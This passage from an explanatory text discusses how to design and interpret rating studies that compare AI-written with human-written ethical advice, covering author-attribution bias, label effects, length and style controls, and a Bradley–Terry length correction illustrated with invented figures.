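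Raters tended to attribute an answer to AI if it was long, had no typing errors, avoided the first person, or used the words "appropriate", "additionally" or "reason". The paper's abstract lists length among the cues that influenced agreement, but the detailed results show no significant link between the two.

These models are now old, and Garcia and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for newer ones. They expect the bias linked to raters' beliefs to be the most lasting finding, because it doesn't depend on a particular model's abilities.

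### How a blind rating stops being blind

Even in a blind rating, raters can infer the author from the prose. If they then give lower ratings to answers they think an AI wrote, the results have the same bias as a labelled comparison, but weaker.

A short calculation shows how much weaker. In the student study, participants picked out the chatbot's passage 71% of the time on average, once they knew there was one. Imagine two equally good answers and raters who choose the one they believe is human 60% of the time. The AI answer then wins

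0.71 × 0.40 + 0.29 × 0.60 = 46%

of the comparisons, although it should win half. If the raters always recognized AI prose, it would win 40%, and if they could only guess at random, it would win 50%.

This bias can't have had much effect on ratings in the student study, because almost none of the participants suggested a non-human author before the researchers mentioned one, although they could recognize GPT-4's prose when asked to look for it. Those data are from the early days of GPT-4. People who now read chatbot prose every day may suspect an AI author without being prompted, so raters today might score the same passages lower.

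The content of advice can also reveal whether a person or a language model wrote it. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) used word lists to compare advice from both, including how often it told the reader to act ("you can leave") and how often it offered sympathy ("that sounds really hard"). The ratio of action language to sympathetic language was about five to one in people's advice and about one to four in the models'. A rater who has noticed this pattern could identify a chatbot even if its answer were short and full of typos.

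A researcher can check whether raters suspected AI authorship by asking them, after the last rating, who they think wrote the answers. An open question is best, because a list of options that includes "AI" would suggest the idea. Comparing the raters who suspected AI with those who didn't would give some indication of how much the suspicion mattered, although the two groups may also differ in how closely they read.

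### The second Wharton experiment

Labels allow a cleaner test than guesses, because the researcher decides who sees them. In their second experiment, Meincke and colleagues randomly divided 642 people from Prolific into three groups. Everyone saw five of the 20 letters to The Ethicist.

| Participants | What they saw | Choices in favour of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 219 | The letter only | 27.4% |
| 211 | The letter and both replies, with the sources named | 46.8% |
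| 212 | The letter and both replies, without the sources | 53.7% |

The first two rows suggest that resistance to AI advice falls sharply once people have read some, though Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the question may explain part of the difference. The first group said whether they would rather get advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT, while the others said which of two replies was more useful. Someone could find ChatGPT's reply more useful and still want to consult a person.

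Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, writes that participants who at first resisted the chatbot's advice became more accepting as they saw its quality. The experiment couldn't show this, because each group answered only one version of the question and nobody's attitude was measured before and after. The experiment also lasted only a single session, so it provides no evidence about people who use a chatbot for months.

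The comparison between the second and third groups is much more reliable, because both groups saw the same replies and answered the same question. Naming the sources reduced the AI's share by about seven percentage points, which turned a narrow win into a narrow loss. On the seven-point scale, Appiah's replies also scored 0.28 points higher than GPT-4's when the sources were named, but GPT-4's scored 0.11 points higher when they were not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

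The labels set a machine against a human expert, so some of the seven points may come from respect for Appiah rather than dislike of AI. *Me vs. the machine?* avoids this problem by comparing AI with an ordinary person. Its participants all read advice written by ChatGPT, but some believed another online worker had written it. Those who knew the real source rated the same advice less effective, lower in quality and less authentic.

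The effect may depend on what raters are judging. *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* (2023) compared ratings made with the author's identity shown and hidden, using advice on social and personal problems. As its title indicates, people thought the AI was less competent but did not think less of its advice. This bias may therefore affect questions about the author, such as which responder is more trustworthy or virtuous, more than questions about the reasons in an answer.

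Four letters in the Wharton experiment were exceptions to the trend, because people chose the AI less often after reading its reply than others had chosen it in advance. These letters tended to be less emotional, and one was about moving unattended beach gear. Meincke and colleagues noticed that Appiah had given clear instructions in these cases, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. This explanation needs a separate test because they looked for it only after seeing the results. It suggests that fluent prose doesn't always make up for advice that avoids the question.

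### Persuasion and reasoning

Terwiesch told Penn Today that he agrees with Appiah's explanation of GPT-4's success, and that AI models have become very good at communicating and at finding people's "sweet spots". The published article also acknowledges the difficulty that participants judged the content of the advice together with how well it was expressed.

A well-reasoned answer gives people good grounds to accept its conclusion. Persuasive answers often do this, but a writer can also persuade by choosing reasons the reader already likes and leaving out awkward facts. If Carol dreads the conversation, for example, a writer could dwell on Denise's happiness and never mention the mortgage, and Carol might agree with every sentence but still get bad advice.

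The question raters answer affects what their ratings measure. Asking "Which response do you agree with more?" comes close to measuring persuasion. Asking "Which response gives better reasons, even if you reject its conclusion?" is better, although a skilful writer can influence that answer too.

A researcher could measure the two separately by writing four versions of the same advice. Two versions would give a sound argument for telling Denise, and two would rest on the false claim that secrets always come out. One of each pair would be plain and the other polished. Different raters would score each version from 1 to 7. Here are some invented results:

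| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Unsound argument | 4.2 | 5.0 |

Polish adds 0.8 points and soundness only 0.4, so the polished but unsound argument scores higher than the plain but sound one. With raters like these, a high score would be better evidence of persuasive writing than of good reasoning. If soundness added 1.5 points and polish 0.2, a researcher could worry much less about style.

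### Length limits, rewriting and swapped labels

The simplest control is a length limit, but a maximum is not enough. In the student study, GPT-4 stayed well below its 600-character limit and still wrote more than the students. A narrow range, such as 330 to 370 characters for every answer, would work better, although a person who has said everything in 200 characters would have to add filler, which models write more smoothly.

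Rewriting the answers can control for other features of style. Garcia and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite davinci-002's answers in simple language, with occasional spelling mistakes and at most 120 characters. They included three human justifications in the prompt for GPT-3.5 to imitate. It made too many mistakes, so the researchers corrected some of them. The final answers matched the human answers in length and number of errors.

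Another 77 of the 230 raters judged these versions. They recognized the AI answers less often (less than 60% of the time in the personal dilemmas), though still more often than chance. They also showed no significant preference for AI in those dilemmas. But davinci-002's original answers had no significant lead there either, so the rewriting may not have removed any preference, and the result may not show that style produced the earlier one. The rewriting did not remove the bias against AI, since raters still agreed less with answers they attributed to it.

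In that experiment only the AI answers changed. It would be fairer to put both answers into the same style. The reply from Carol's plain-spoken friend could become:

> Carol should tell Denise. The conversation will be unpleasant, and Denise may not speak to her for a while. But Carol would want to know if she were in Denise's place, and she would be furious to learn that a friend had known all along. Carol should not tell her by text.

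The rewritten version keeps all the reasons but loses the sense that the adviser would find the situation hard too, which may have been why Carol trusted the advice. A language model doing the rewriting may also fix a weak argument or add a new reason. Someone who doesn't know the study's purpose should compare the versions and list any reason that appears in only one.

Swapping author labels measures how beliefs about the author affect ratings. Some raters see an answer with its true label and others see it with a false one, which gives four combinations of author and label. The scores below are again invented.

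| | Labelled "human" | Labelled "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Human answer | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| AI answer | 5.2 | 4.8 |

With true labels, the human answer leads by 5.0 to 4.8. That lead comes entirely from the labels, because the AI answer scores 0.2 higher when both have the same label, and labeling either answer "AI" lowers its score by 0.4. *Me vs. the machine?* tested only AI answers, under both labels, so it shows that a label matters but not whether human writing loses as much when people believe a machine wrote it.

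Using false labels means deceiving participants, so the researcher has to tell them the truth afterwards. The labels also work only if participants believe them. A rater who sees "Additionally" and no first person in an answer labelled "human" may ignore the label, which would make its effect seem smaller than it is.

### A length term in the Bradley–Terry model

When answers differ in length, a researcher can also try to correct for it statistically. The Bradley–Terry model can include a term for length:

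ln[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = βᵢ − βⱼ + γ(*L*ᵢ − *L*ⱼ) / 100

*P* is the probability that answer *i* beats answer *j*. The left-hand side is the log-odds of *P*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. *L* is an answer's length in characters, and γ is the gain in log-odds from an extra 100 characters. The strengths β now describe how the answers would compare at equal length.

In an invented study, an AI system wins 58% of its comparisons with human answers, and its answers are always 80 characters longer. Assume that γ is 0.2. The calculation has three steps:

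1. The observed log-odds are ln(0.58 / 0.42) = 0.32.
2. Length accounts for 0.2 × 80 / 100 = 0.16, which leaves 0.16.
3. Log-odds of 0.16 correspond to a win rate of 1 / (1 + e^−0.16), or about 54%.

About half of the system's lead is therefore due to length, if the assumption is right. Other values of γ lead to quite different conclusions:

| γ per 100 characters | Win rate at equal length |
|---|---|
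| 0 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 54% |
| 0.4 | 50% |

The researcher must therefore estimate γ instead of assuming it, but this invented study couldn't. If the AI answer is always exactly 80 characters longer, a strong system with a small length effect produces the same choices as a weak system with a large one. Estimating γ requires pairs in which the length difference varies, including some where the human answer is longer.

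Passage length varied somewhat in the student study, from 192 to 560 characters for the students and from 331 to 467 for GPT-4. But the study has only ten pairs of passages, and so only ten differences in length. Thousands of extra raters would make the measured preference within each pair more precise, but they would not add more differences in length. A study that plans to correct for length needs many more cases.

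### When length and clarity carry reasons

All these controls face the same objection. An answer may be longer because it gives more reasons, or clearer because its author understood the problem, and removing the difference in style then also removes some of the difference in reasoning.

The multi-perspective answer about Carol is about 60 characters longer than the one that argues from consequences alone. It includes an 89-character sentence saying that Carol saw only one kiss and that reporting more would be unfair to the husband. Without that sentence, the answer would be the shorter of the two but would lose one of its moral considerations. If raters preferred the full answer because of that sentence, a statistical model with a length term could wrongly attribute their preference to length.

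Clarity raises a similar problem. Raters can check an argument more easily when its premises are in order, but that order may reflect the author's work in figuring out how they fit together. Directness is also partly a matter of content. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, "you can leave" and "that sounds really hard" differ in wording, but only the first answers someone who has asked what to do. Making the two replies equally direct would require changing the advice.

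The objection is right about length that comes with extra reasons, but it doesn't justify rewarding padding. A researcher can separate the two by having raters compare padded copies of answers with the originals, as in tests of AI judges. The γ estimated from these comparisons measures the effect of extra words alone, so using it in the correction preserves an answer's credit for additional reasons. The padding has to be sensible, because obvious repetition could annoy raters and make it seem that length itself lowers ratings.

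### Longer answers from several perspectives

Multi-perspective answers are especially likely to gain from length, because each new viewpoint needs at least a sentence. A matched comparison can usefully include a third answer, a copy of the single-perspective answer padded to the length of the multi-perspective one. Suppose the multi-perspective answer beats the original single-perspective answer 62% of the time, and the padded copy beats that original 54% of the time. In log-odds, these leads are 0.49 and 0.16. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the difference of 0.33 means that the multi-perspective answer should beat the padded copy 58% of the time. Raters can then compare those two directly to check the prediction.

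An equal length limit also restricts a multi-perspective answer more than a single-perspective one. With 300 characters, an answer that draws on four viewpoints has about 75 for each, barely enough to name them. The consequentialist answer can use all 300 to discuss the mortgage, the friendship and the chance that the affair comes out. If the multi-perspective answer loses at that length, it might be only because it had no room to weigh anything. Comparing the answers at both 300 and 900 characters would show whether its performance depends on length.

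Beliefs about the author could distort this comparison even when the same model writes both answers. Garcia and colleagues found that raters tended to attribute rewritten answers to AI when they contained words associated with weighing costs and benefits, such as "save" and "sacrificing". The models were no more utilitarian than the human writers, so this tendency seems to reflect what people expect of machines. A baseline answer that considers only consequences might therefore lose votes because it seems more machine-like than one that also mentions loyalty and honesty. But a multi-perspective answer could also seem machine-written if it links its points with words like "additionally".

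The study also cannot show how raters would treat an answer that lists several views but reaches no conclusion, because Garcia and colleagues removed replies that said "it depends" or argued both sides without committing to a judgement. A rating study of multi-perspective answers should keep such replies, record that they reach no conclusion, and ask raters at the end who they think wrote them.
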